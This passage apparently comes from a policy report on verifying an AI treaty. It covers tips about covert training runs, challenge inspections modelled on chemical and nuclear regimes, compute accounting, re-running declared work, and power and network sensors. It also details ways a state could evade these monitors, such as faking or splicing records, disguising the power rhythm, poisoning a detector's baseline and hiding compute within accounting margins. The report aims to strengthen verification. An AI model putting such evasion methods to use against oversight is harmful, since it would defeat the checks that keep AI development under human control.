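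A competent rival planting a false tip would search satellite pictures for a new site with a substation and a cooling plant, then recruit two employees to name it. The pictures would seem to confirm the tip only because the rival had used them to choose the building. In the example, the probability should therefore stay near 9% (or lower, if planted tips are common) instead of rising to 50%. Corroboration has to come from something the rival could not have seen when it chose the building, such as a chip supplier's delivery records.

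The Verifier should also ask where each piece of evidence came from. If the same government supplied the satellite pictures, an intercepted telephone call and an introduction to the witness, they amount to one source. The problem is harder when the Verifier is itself the Prover's rival, as it would be in an agreement between the United States and China alone, because the Prover will suspect every tip. A neutral intermediary would help a good deal if it could confirm that the source had access to the information without revealing the source's name.

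Punishing false reports is a weaker defence than it seems, because a foreign intelligence service can protect its agents from punishment, while an honest engineer who misread a floor plan has no such protection. Penalties should apply only to people who knowingly lied.

### Choosing the next measure

Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous findings, in rough order of severity. Here they are applied to the covert run, assuming that the chips are in a hidden building:

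| Response | What the Verifier might do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Ask what a dozen buildings are for, to hide which one is in the tip | It warns the Prover |
| Focused investigation | Order more satellite pictures, trace chip sales, interview more staff, ask to visit the site | It costs too much to do everywhere |
| More intrusive checks | Count the chips and compare serial numbers with the register | It may expose other secrets at the site |
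| Precautionary pause | Demand that the chips be switched off during the inquiry | It is expensive if the tip is wrong |
| Partial penalty | Apply part of a sanction, or threaten to | It may punish a Prover that has complied |

How sure the Verifier needs to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If *W* is the harm from taking a measure against a Prover that has complied, and *M* is the harm from holding back when the violation is real, the measure is worth taking when the probability of a violation exceeds *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*). If a mistaken visit does a tenth as much harm as a missed violation, the threshold is about 9%, which the two reports alone just reach. The threshold rises to 50% for a pause that, if mistaken, does as much harm as a missed violation. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but negotiators could agree on rough thresholds before either side knows which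 of them will be accused.

So two reports would justify a question and some satellite pictures at once, and perhaps a request to visit. The Verifier should set a deadline of a few days, because the run performs about 7 × 10²³ operations a day, roughly 70% of the total the MIRI draft allows for a model. If the steps were taken one after another and each took two weeks, the run could finish before anyone arrived.

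More intrusive checks matter most for declared clusters. Baker and colleagues suggest letting compliance tests output more than a yes or no, then allowing more people to read the declarations, beginning with the Prover's own employees. The last resort is for the Verifier to read the Prover's code, which gives up confidentiality. The Verifier should never need to do that for a hidden building, because counting the chips is enough to prove the violation.

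A pause costs less if it covers only the suspect cluster. At $2 per chip-hour, the price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100 in another calculation, switching off 20,000 chips costs about $1 million a day. Switching off a million chips across a country would cost about $48 million a day. But a Prover that denies having the cluster can't switch it off without admitting it exists, and a pause at the declared sites would leave the hidden cluster running. A pause is therefore much more useful when the covert run is in a declared data centre.

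Partial penalties are meant for a Prover that commits many small violations, each too ambiguous to punish on its own. If five separate incidents each have a 30% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 83%, assuming they are independent. A Verifier that judged each incident separately would never act. However, partial penalties also reward a rival for planting false tips, since five of them could bring a sanction without any proven violation. A penalty for refusing to answer questions or admit inspectors is safer, because only the Prover can commit that offence.

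## Inspecting a suspected site without exposing what it holds

An inspector visiting the building named in a tip can soon tell whether it holds thousands of AI chips. But the choice of building may show the Prover that someone reported it, and the inspector may see technology that a rival would like to have. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for protecting a host's technology during such a visit, but it does much less to protect the person whose information led to the inspection.

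### Hiding the tip among other visits

If a Verifier inspects only when it has a tip, every inspection reveals that there was one. It should therefore also inspect buildings it has no tip about, and these have to resemble the suspect building. For example, random checks of declared data centres would not hide that a tip prompted the inspection of an unlisted warehouse.

Suppose a country has 60 large buildings that draw enough power for an illegal cluster but are missing from its Declaration, such as factories, cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres. The Prover thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will report a particular one of them this year. If the Verifier visited only reported buildings, a visit would turn that 10% into near certainty. If it also made enough random visits that an unreported building had a one-in-three chance of a visit each year, Bayes' rule gives the Prover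 a much weaker conclusion:

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × ⅓) = 25%

Visiting all 60 would leave the estimate at 10%, because the Prover would then learn nothing from a visit. A one-in-three chance of a visit takes about 20 visits a year, which is also the MIRI draft's limit on challenge inspections in any one country.

A Prover that is hiding chips will start out more suspicious, since it knows how many people could have reported it. If it initially puts the probability that someone did at 79%, which is the chance that at least one of 30 witnesses reports, the same visit raises its estimate to 92%. Random visits can't stop a guilty Prover from suspecting a leak, but they leave it with no proof of one and 30 possible sources.

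The Verifier could set its visit dates by secret lottery at the start of the year, so that the date of a visit doesn't expose the source. A tip would then change only which building the inspectors visit next. With 20 visits spread evenly over the year, inspectors would wait about nine days on average to act on a tip. In that time, the run on 20,000 chips performs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times the limit in the MIRI draft.

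The same method works inside a site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host protect sensitive buildings by asking inspectors to choose a set number of rooms and keeping the rest closed. Suppose a site has 40 halls, two of them hold the chips, and the inspectors may open ten. If they chose all ten at random, they would have a 44% chance of finding any chips. If a tip names a hall, they can choose that one and nine others at random. They will find the chips if the tip is right, and the host sees only a list of ten halls. This works because the convention lets inspectors choose the rooms instead of having them drawn by lot, so they can use what the insider told them.

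### The chemical weapons procedure

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives every member the right to have any place on another member's territory inspected. The member sends its request to the director-general of the OPCW and to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. The Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision. Preparations for the inspection continue while the Council decides.

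The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which is Part X of its Verification Annex, sets the timetable. For a site that the host has not declared, the latest permitted times are as follows, counted from the team's arrival in the country:

| Hours after arrival | What happens |
|---|---|
| −12 | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
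| 24 | The host accepts the boundary the accuser has drawn around the site, or proposes a wider one |
| 36 | The team reaches the site and starts watching the exits |
| 108 | The host lets the team in, even if they still disagree about the boundary |
| 108 to 192 | The team inspects for up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees |

A host can therefore keep inspectors outside for five days after learning where they are going. The covert run would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. Removing the evidence would be harder. 20,000 chips fill 625 racks, at eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, so the host would have to take out one rack roughly every 12 minutes. Inspectors may check departing lorries but may not search people or private cars. The inspection is weakest in the first 24 hours, when the host doesn't yet have to record what leaves. An AI treaty should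 require the host to start recording as soon as it gets notice, and satellite monitoring of the gates should begin before then.

Under the convention, the accuser may send an observer if the host agrees. The observer can advise the inspectors and stay in contact with the accuser's embassy throughout the inspection. The convention bars nationals of both countries from the inspection team. An AI treaty could omit the observer, who would probably be an expert from the rival state.

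Once inside, the team works under managed access. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitution's rules on property and searches, but may protect national security and confidential information that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. It may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, or, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

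In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspicion. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive method they consider acceptable and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

Most of these rules would suit a data centre, but the right to log off computers would not. Logging off hides production figures in a chemical plant, but in a data centre it could end the training run that the inspectors came to find. An AI treaty could let the host cover every screen but forbid it to stop jobs, delete logs or cut the power.

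The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its office. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can object to the inclusion of confidential information, but the OPCW's staff decide what to remove. The OPCW keeps details that bear on the suspicion in a protected appendix. The report must also describe how much access the host gave, so a host that covered half the building can't expect to be cleared. The Executive Council then considers whether there was a violation and whether the accuser abused its right to request the inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the costs.

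### Why nobody has used it

The OPCW carried out over 5,500 routine inspections between April 1997 and June 2014, according to a fact sheet from the American Chemical Society. The convention had 193 members in December 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. Although members have had suspicions about one another, none appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection.

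The most obvious occasion was Syria. In 2013 the Executive Council went beyond the convention and told OPCW staff to inspect any site that a member linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme, unless the director-general thought it unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council could not have stopped such an inspection, but nobody asked for one. Trapp (2019) suggests in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that members feared the political risks of the formal procedures, and that a failed investigation might also have damaged those procedures.

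The director-general instead set up a fact-finding mission and a team to check Syria's declaration, both with the Syrian government's consent. This let inspectors start work, but Trapp points out that their terms depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. That left them open to accusations of bias. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes after a chemical attack in Douma. It also questions the choice of one of the strikes' targets.

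Something similar has happened over Sudan. In January 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the head of Sudan's army over alleged chemical weapons use, without publishing its evidence. Sudan denied the charge and complained that Washington had not gone through the OPCW, according to the Arms Control Association's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*. Mauritania (2025) took a milder step in June, asking the Executive Council to help clarify the reports. The convention gives an accused state ten days to answer a request for clarification. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) called on all members to support an investigation, including by challenge inspection. In September 2026, experts were still demanding an inquiry and the OPCW said clarification was continuing, according to The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan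 chlorine attack inquiry* (2026).

The convention's disclosure rule may also deter governments from requesting inspections. The accuser has to supply "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion, and the director-general passes the request on to the accused. A government whose evidence came from a spy or a defector would have good reason to prefer sanctions, which it can impose without disclosing that evidence. An AI treaty should let the cleared intermediary certify that the grounds are sufficient and tell the host only which site the inspectors will visit and which rule is in question.

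The Arms Control Association (2021) recommended that members set a precedent for challenge inspections. The longer a procedure goes unused, the harder it becomes to use, because the first request looks like an extraordinary accusation. If an AI inspectorate made random visits from its first year, a visit prompted by a tip would look like any other.

### Short-notice visits by nuclear inspectors

The Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1997, comes closer to that arrangement. It gives inspectors "complementary access" to places beyond those with declared nuclear material, to look for undeclared work. The IAEA's staff choose the place without a council vote. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting.

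The host can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others make nuclear weapons, but inspectors must still be able to get credible assurance that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. This standard is firmer than the chemical weapons rule, under which the host must make every reasonable effort. The IAEA also has to give written reasons for a visit, so the protocol hides a source little better than the chemical weapons rule does.

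The International Atomic Energy Agency has some experience inspecting secret machines. At uranium enrichment plants, it must check that the centrifuges are not making material for bombs without exposing their design, which would help others build such plants. Under arrangements dating from the 1980s, inspectors enter the centrifuge halls at short notice and look mainly at the pipes connecting the machines, since changing the plant's product would usually mean changing the pipes. Inspectors at an AI site could similarly look at the racks and cables without examining the software.

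Inspectors still depend on the host to let them in. In 1993 the IAEA used its separate power to demand a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, after the United States supplied satellite pictures. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal helped establish that North Korea was in breach, though no one could tell from it how much plutonium the country had.

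### Who can stop an inspection

Scher and colleagues say they modelled the inspections in Article X of the MIRI draft on the procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any party may request an inspection, and the draft's Executive Council may also propose one after its analysts have studied the available information. The host has to open the site within 24 hours, much sooner than under the convention. The accuser and the accused both have to approve the inspectors, who may pass on only information relevant to the agreement.

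The draft, however, reverses the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule by requiring a consensus of the Executive Council to approve a challenge inspection. The Council's first members are the United States and China, and the draft has no rule that excludes a member accused of a violation. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 39 members who may vote oppose it, so nine members can let it proceed by not opposing it. The table applies both rules to the draft's two-member Council.

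| Case | MIRI draft: both must approve | Chemical weapons rule: three-quarters must object |
|---|---|---|
| The United States accuses China | China can block it | Neither may vote, so it goes ahead |
| The United States accuses an ally of China | China can block it | China's objection alone is not enough, so it goes ahead |
| One small state accuses another | Either power can block it | Both powers would have to object |

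The draft therefore fails in the most important case, since the United States and China are the states most able to hide a large training run. The accused member also learns of the request while the Council is discussing it, before the 24 hours begin. Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections a critical function, because without a credible threat of detection each side may fear that the other will cheat. That threat is not very credible if the suspect can veto the inspection.

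Article XII makes the veto more dangerous because it lets a party with credible evidence of a violation take "Protective Actions", which may include sabotage and military strikes. As drafted, the United States would need China's consent to inspect a suspected Chinese data centre but could attack it without that consent. Protective Actions are supposed to be a last resort, but the Council reviews them only after they have begun.

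The argument for consensus is reasonable, since the two powers may refuse to sign a treaty that lets others send inspectors to their military bases, and a treaty that omits either of them would achieve little. But adopting the chemical weapons rule unchanged would leave a two-member Council unable to stop even a malicious request from one member against the other. A quota would be a better compromise. New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year at each other's declared bases, with no vote on any of them. The MIRI draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country. It could let each power demand five of those without a vote and leave the rest to the Council, with a recusal rule. A rival could then use at most five inspections a year to look for secrets.

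Joint approval of inspectors could become a second veto if the accused rejected every name. The draft asks its technical body to keep lists of approved inspectors, but it should also forbid either side from removing names after an inspection request. The draft also lets officials from any party inspect people and vehicles leaving the site while the host prepares it. American officials could then go through a Chinese engineer's laptop, which may hold far more secrets than the inspectors would see inside the site. The treaty should restrict these searches to objects large enough to be servers and have neutral staff carry them out.

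The promise to pass on only pertinent information also protects less than it seems to, because the draft's unfiltered sharing with the United States and China includes inspection results. The inspectors would have to leave secrets out of their notes, since nobody could remove them later.

### Inside a data centre

One rack with four eight-chip servers holds 32 chips like the H100, twice what the MIRI draft allows outside a declared facility. Inspectors could therefore prove a violation in a hidden building by opening a single rack.

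Inspectors can estimate the scale of the violation by counting racks from the aisle and opening a sample. If the host says that the building is an ordinary data centre but has put AI chips in a tenth of the racks, opening 20 at random gives an 88% chance of finding at least one rack with AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly proposes that inspectors of the largest clusters look only at randomly chosen chips or racks, to protect trade secrets. However, those inspectors would only be checking whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment.

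A set of rules for the example building might look like this:

| Part of the site | What inspectors may do | What the host may cover | What an expert could still work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | Count them all and open a sample of their choice | The inside of every other rack | The generation of chip, from the size and cooling of the racks |
| Chips | Photograph the type and serial number in the sample, and compare them with the register | Any custom parts around them | Whether the host has parts that nobody else sells |
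| Cables | See whether racks are linked into one cluster, at a few points the inspectors choose | The rest of the cabling | Roughly how much data the chips exchange |
| Power and cooling | Read hourly averages and the maximum capacity | Readings for each second or minute | How many chips the building could support |
| Storage | Seal the drives where they are | Everything on them | The approximate amount of data |
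| Screens, papers and whiteboards | Nothing | All of them | Nothing, if the covers stay on |

The cables need particular care during an inspection. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Thick bundles of cable between racks therefore suggest to the Verifier that the site is a training cluster. But the full layout would show a specialist how the Prover's engineers made 20,000 chips work together, which could help a rival build a better cluster. The Verifier can confirm that the links exist from a few glimpses, without seeing the full layout.

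Inspectors also can't forget what they have seen, so it matters who they are. A technician who can identify a chip and read a meter is qualified to inspect a hidden building. A researcher who designs training runs would understand much more of what they saw, and the team hardly needs one unless the dispute is about what the chips computed. Photographs can be reviewed before anybody leaves. Under the chemical weapons rules, the host's staff take them at the inspectors' request, so the host can check that the background shows nothing sensitive, such as a whiteboard.

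Inspectors may arrive after the chips have gone. An empty hall with 30 megawatts of cooling, new cable trays and floor marks from 625 racks would be strong evidence that equipment had been there, though the host could say it was waiting for a delivery. Records of the site's power use over the previous three months would then be more useful than anything in the hall.

If the chips are there, the inspectors should make sure they stay until the dispute is over. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting cameras inside data centres, pointed at the chips, to show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies them. A camera aimed at a rack door shows very little that a rival could use. They also suggest joint monitoring of the gates, and think the existing fences and security cameras would mostly be good enough for this if both sides could monitor them. The IAEA already monitors nuclear facilities this way,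 with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

Military clusters will be the hardest to inspect. Article VII of the MIRI draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities, but it applies to clusters a state has declared. At a hidden military site, the host might agree to cover everything except the racks and let two inspectors from neutral countries walk down one agreed aisle. This would show whether AI chips are there, but not what they have been computing, because permitted and forbidden work run on the same machines.

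### Vladimir Pasechnik and the 1991 visits

Soviet biologists took advantage of the same ambiguity. Vladimir Pasechnik ran an institute in Leningrad that belonged to Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that developed medicines. In October 1989 he defected to Britain during a trip to France. He told British intelligence that Biopreparat was a cover for a biological weapons programme much larger than Western governments had suspected, and that its scientists had developed antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria.

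Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Soviet leaders, who denied it but eventually agreed to visits. In January 1991 a joint British and American team went to four Biopreparat sites, including Pasechnik's old institute. The Soviet authorities had already learned from his disappearance who had talked and roughly what he knew, and had had 15 months to prepare. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head at the time, helped organise the deception and defected to the United States the following year. By his account, staff hid or removed incriminating material and used up the visitors' time with speeches, long meals and slow drives.

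The visitors still saw a lot. At Obolensk, near Moscow, they found large fermenters and chambers for testing how germs spread through the air. The lights in one chamber didn't work, and a host tried to stop a visitor from using a torch. The steel walls had marks that looked like explosion damage. The hosts blamed careless workmen for the marks. At Vector, a virus laboratory in Siberia, a scientist mentioned work on smallpox, and senior staff then tried to take the answer back.

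The team went home convinced that Pasechnik was right, but it had no weapon, document or official admission to prove it. The hosts said they were developing vaccines and defences, which might also have required fermenters and test chambers. Pasechnik's account gave meaning to the dents in the wall, which in turn made his account more believable, but a sceptic could still explain away each piece of evidence.

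The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection procedure, so the two sides improvised. The later chemical weapons rules would have helped somewhat. A host that kept a chamber dark would have had to show what it was for some other way, and the inspectors' report would have recorded how far the host cooperated. But the 84-hour limit on inspections in those rules would have made the long lunches an even more effective delaying tactic. An AI treaty should not count delays caused by the host toward the time limit.

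In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed, and that September Russia agreed with Britain and the United States on further visits. The visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s after disputes over access. Western inspectors never entered Russia's military biological laboratories, so they could not establish whether all the work there had ended.

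## Checking what the chips computed without reading the model

An inspector who counts 20,000 chips in a declared data centre has confirmed the register, but doesn't know what the chips computed. Suppose the Prover declared that the chips were used all spring to answer customers' queries, and an engineer reports that they were used to train a model. The Verifier could settle the matter by reading the logs and the code, but would also learn the training method. The alternative is to test the Declaration in a place that only a short verdict can leave.

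### Adding up the chip-hours

In compute accounting, the Prover has to explain nearly all the time its chips were available. Twenty thousand chips provide 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose the Prover's records list queries that took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to answer. At full speed, one chip performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the records explain this many chip-hours:

1.2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × utilisation)

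At 40% utilisation, that comes to 8.3 million chip-hours. The other 34.9 million would be enough for about 5 × 10²⁵ operations of training, 50 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

The Prover could reply that its chips were inefficient and reached only 8% utilisation, so the queries account for all the chip time. The Verifier can't dismiss this, because utilisation varies from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, according to Baker and colleagues. They suggest that the Verifier assume efficient operation and give honest Provers technical help to achieve it, perhaps with compensation. Without that help, an honest company with mediocre engineers would appear to have violated the agreement.

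Even good accounting leaves a margin of error. If the Prover can finish its declared work in 95% of the time the Verifier allows, it can use the other 5% for something else. The table shows what covert training could fit in that 5% over 90 days, assuming it reaches 40% utilisation.

| Chips at the site | Chip-hours available | Chip-hours in a 5% margin | Training that could hide there | Multiple of the MIRI limit |
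|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 43.2 million | 2.2 million | 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations | 3 |
| 100,000 | 216 million | 10.8 million | 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations | 16 |
| 400,000 | 864 million | 43.2 million | 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations | 62 |

At the largest site, the whole example run could fit within the accounting's margin of error. If the engineer's tip says which hall held the 20,000 chips, the Verifier can do the accounting for that hall alone, where the same percentage error covers much less computation.

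### Re-running part of the declared work

The accounting also assumes that the query records are genuine. To check them, Baker and colleagues propose re-running part of the declared work in a trusted cluster. The Verifier supplies and operates the computers, so that the Prover can't rig the result. The Prover controls the room around them, where it can block radio signals, search people on their way out and check that only the agreed output leaves. For the example site, the procedure might be:

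1. During the spring, the Prover regularly sends the Verifier hashes of its records, each covering a batch of queries, the answers, and the model that produced them.
2. After the tip, the Verifier chooses which batches to check.
3. The Prover loads those records and the model into the trusted cluster, which recalculates the hashes to confirm that nobody has changed the records since the spring.
4. The cluster runs the same queries through the model and compares the answers with the recorded ones.
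5. One combined verdict comes out, such as "match" or "mismatch".

The Verifier doesn't need to check many records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching a Prover that falsified one record in a thousand, however many records there are. If the Prover invented half the records to hide a training run, five checks would have a 97% chance of catching it. As with site visits, the Verifier should hide the tip by mixing batches from the months named in the tip with others chosen at random.

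This works only if the Prover kept the records. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them costs about 0.01% as much as processing them, but the records may contain customers' private information. The researchers suggest deleting records after a short period, perhaps days, but a tip in June about events in March would then come too late. Another of their suggestions suits a reporting channel better. The Verifier picks a small random sample using only the hashes, and the Prover keeps just that sample, which it could store for a year or more.

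Checking declared training takes more computation than checking declared queries. If the Prover saved a copy of the model every hour, the Verifier could start from one copy, repeat an hour of training, and see whether the result matches the next copy. Repeating 60 of the 2,160 hours would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips about 50 days. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system called AFTUNE that allows smaller checks. It divides the model into blocks of layers and records the data passing between them, so a checker can re-run one block for a few steps. AFTUNE is designed for customers who pay a company to adapt a model, and such a company has far fewer resources for cheating than a state has.

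### Ways to fake the records

A successful re-run shows that the declared work is reproducible, but the Prover may have used less computing power on that work than it claims. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The Prover could submit the same queries for two different sites, engineer a model whose answers a much smaller model can predict, or add pointless calculations to its declared code and never run them. The Verifier can search for duplicates and require the Prover to reproduce intermediate results as well as answers. Baker and colleagues consider the pointless calculations the hardest to catch.

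The Prover can also fake a training record by joining parts of different training runs and presenting them as one. Each part passes the test because only the join is false. If there is one false join among 2,160 hourly segments, checking 60 at random finds it less than 3% of the time. The Verifier therefore needs tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights. It can also require the Prover to start from random weights and use the data in a random order that the Prover didn't choose. But a random order fixed in advance doesn't work when the model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested these defences only in a few experiments, and nobody has shown that they would stop unknown attacks.

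### Results that do not repeat exactly

An honest re-run can also give a slightly different result. Computers round most decimal numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. In a common number format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. AI chips divide a sum among thousands of small processors, which may finish in a different order each time. Over a long training run, these differences can accumulate.

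Baker and colleagues think there are fairly simple ways to make query answering exactly repeatable. The Prover can record the random numbers it used, keep queries in their original batches, and do the arithmetic in whole numbers, whose sums don't depend on the order of addition. Training is harder to repeat, though Google says it trained its first Gemini models on fully repeatable infrastructure. Where exact repetition is impossible, the Verifier has to accept any result within a tolerance, and a cheating Prover can try to stay within it. A Verifier that doesn't trust the Prover's chips may want to use a different type, but the tolerance then has to be wider.

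### What power sensors can add

The Prover in the example says its chips were running at 8%, and the engineer says they were training. A power meter alone can't settle which is true, because the energy a chip needs for each operation varies with the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the Prover controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this energy on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, and found a 25-fold range. A Prover can therefore reduce the energy its declared work uses and use the difference for secret work.

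In one of their experiments, a cheating run drew the same energy as an honest one while hiding computation equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. The example run uses 40%. The hidden operations were simpler than those in real training, so the experiment probably overstates how much a cheater could hide, but total energy alone clearly isn't enough to refute the engineer's tip. The theoretical maximum the Prover could hide was 116% of capacity. It can exceed 100% because the secret work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

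Re-running the declared work lowers the ceiling on secret work to 34% of the chips' capacity, if the declared work needs about as much energy on the Verifier's chips as on the Prover's. The ceiling falls to 5.9% if the Verifier can also assume that the secret work resembles an ordinary language model and that the chip was never cold. The example run would then be detectable. But both reductions require the Verifier to know the chips' clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method for that is ready to deploy. Even 5.9% of the capacity of 20,000 chips over 90 days is about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, nine times the MIRI limit.

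The pattern of power use is more informative than the total. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering queries doesn't produce this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that looks for the rhythm using one meter for the whole site. In simulations, it found at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations of a site answering queries.

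The operator can disguise the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. The most effective version hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small tests, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%, which would stretch the 90-day run to between 174 and 330 days.

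If a real detector worked as well as the simulated one, it could nearly settle whether the tip was right. In the earlier example, two reports gave a 9% probability of a violation. An alarm over a full day would raise that to about 99%, and silence would lower it to about 1%. These figures are rough because nobody has tried the detector at a real data centre and some other kinds of work have a similar rhythm. The detector would be useless if the Prover had declared a permitted training run at the same site, because the rhythm doesn't show which model the chips are training.

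Sensors on individual chips can make finer distinctions. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to one Nvidia H200 and recorded it doing declared work. Software flagged anything that looked different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among queries, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 20,000 chips would produce about 55,000 false alarms a day. But a real training run would set off thousands of sensors together, so the Verifier could ignore scattered alarms and look for simultaneous ones in the hall the engineer named.

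The method is weakest while the Verifier is recording permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the software learns to treat training as normal. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold was enough to stop the monitor from raising any alarm during one type of covert run. The Verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and later run some training itself to check that the alarm still works. The test was limited to a tiny model on one chip and to cheats that did not adapt to the detector.

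All these sensors have to be in place before the violation. A sensor installed after the tip could detect a run that is still going, but it could not show what happened in the spring. A treaty would therefore have to require continuous recording at declared sites, with the readings sealed until someone had a reason to open them.

### Network taps and signed logs

Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would sit on every data line into and out of a data centre and hash the traffic. An optical splitter would let the Prover confirm that the Verifier receives only hashes. If the Prover sent a newly trained model out of the building, the hashes would cover it, and the Verifier could require the Prover to bring the matching data to a trusted cluster. A model with 690 billion weights takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which is hard to disguise as answers to customers. But the device would miss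 a model that stayed in the building or was carried out on a drive. It has not been built, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months.

Taps between the servers could capture data from the training itself. But at 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. Baker and colleagues say it is an unsolved problem to work out from such samples whether the servers ran only the declared code.

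The chips could also keep their own records. Many recent AI chips support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. The chip then signs the result. Chips with such features could in principle also sign a log of everything they ran. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential computing for safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

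A signed log would be more useful for confirming a tip than for refuting it. If the log records training in April, the Prover is unlikely to have forged evidence against itself. If it records only queries, the Prover may have broken the chip's security and forged the log, which is easier for someone who owns the chip and can take it apart. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. They doubt that the current and next generations of AI chips will be secure enough.

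Some treaty rules could make the question easier to answer. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but only a slow connection to other groups, fast enough to send text but too slow to train a large model across groups. If the example site had such limits, an inspector could test the engineer's tip largely by checking that the slow connections were still in place. Scher and Thiergart think these limits would need only minor changes to existing technology, whereas most of the methods they review need years of research.

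### The warhead behind the barrier

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem with warheads. Measuring the radiation from a warhead can confirm that it contains plutonium, but a detailed measurement also reveals design secrets. Engineers therefore developed information barriers, devices that analyse the measurement internally and show only whether the object passed or failed.

In 2007, Britain and Norway began work on verifying warhead dismantlement, and together they built an information barrier, a gamma-ray detector with a green light and a red light. In an exercise in Norway in 2009, the Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state and the British played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead.

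The exercises showed that measuring the object was easier than trusting the device. The host worried that the device might store or transmit the measurement, and the inspectors worried that the host might have rigged it to show a green light. Neither could rely on equipment the other supplied, so the two countries designed the device jointly and kept it simple. Even then, inspectors could not easily prove that a given unit matched the agreed design. Once a unit has measured a real warhead, the host won't let inspectors take it away and open it, in case it still holds secrets. A partial solution is to build several identical units and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart.

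A trusted cluster is an information barrier for software, but it is much harder to inspect. The British and Norwegian device did one simple task, while an H100 chip contains 80 billion transistors and can run almost any program. Harack and colleagues say nobody can check the whole structure of a leading chip without destroying it. The two sides could choose chips at random from a large batch and destroy some of them to look for tampering. But if a manufacturer had built the same hidden flaw into every chip, comparing the samples would not reveal it.

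Harack and colleagues propose that the parties build the cluster together at a neutral site, inspect its hardware jointly and monitor it continuously. Sensors and network devices can use simpler chips from older factories, which both sides could inspect or manufacture together. For the cluster itself, which needs fast chips, Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover convert its code to run on chips the Verifier trusts. Imitating the Prover's chips in software would avoid using them, but it takes roughly 10,000 times as much computing, so it could check only tiny pieces of the work.

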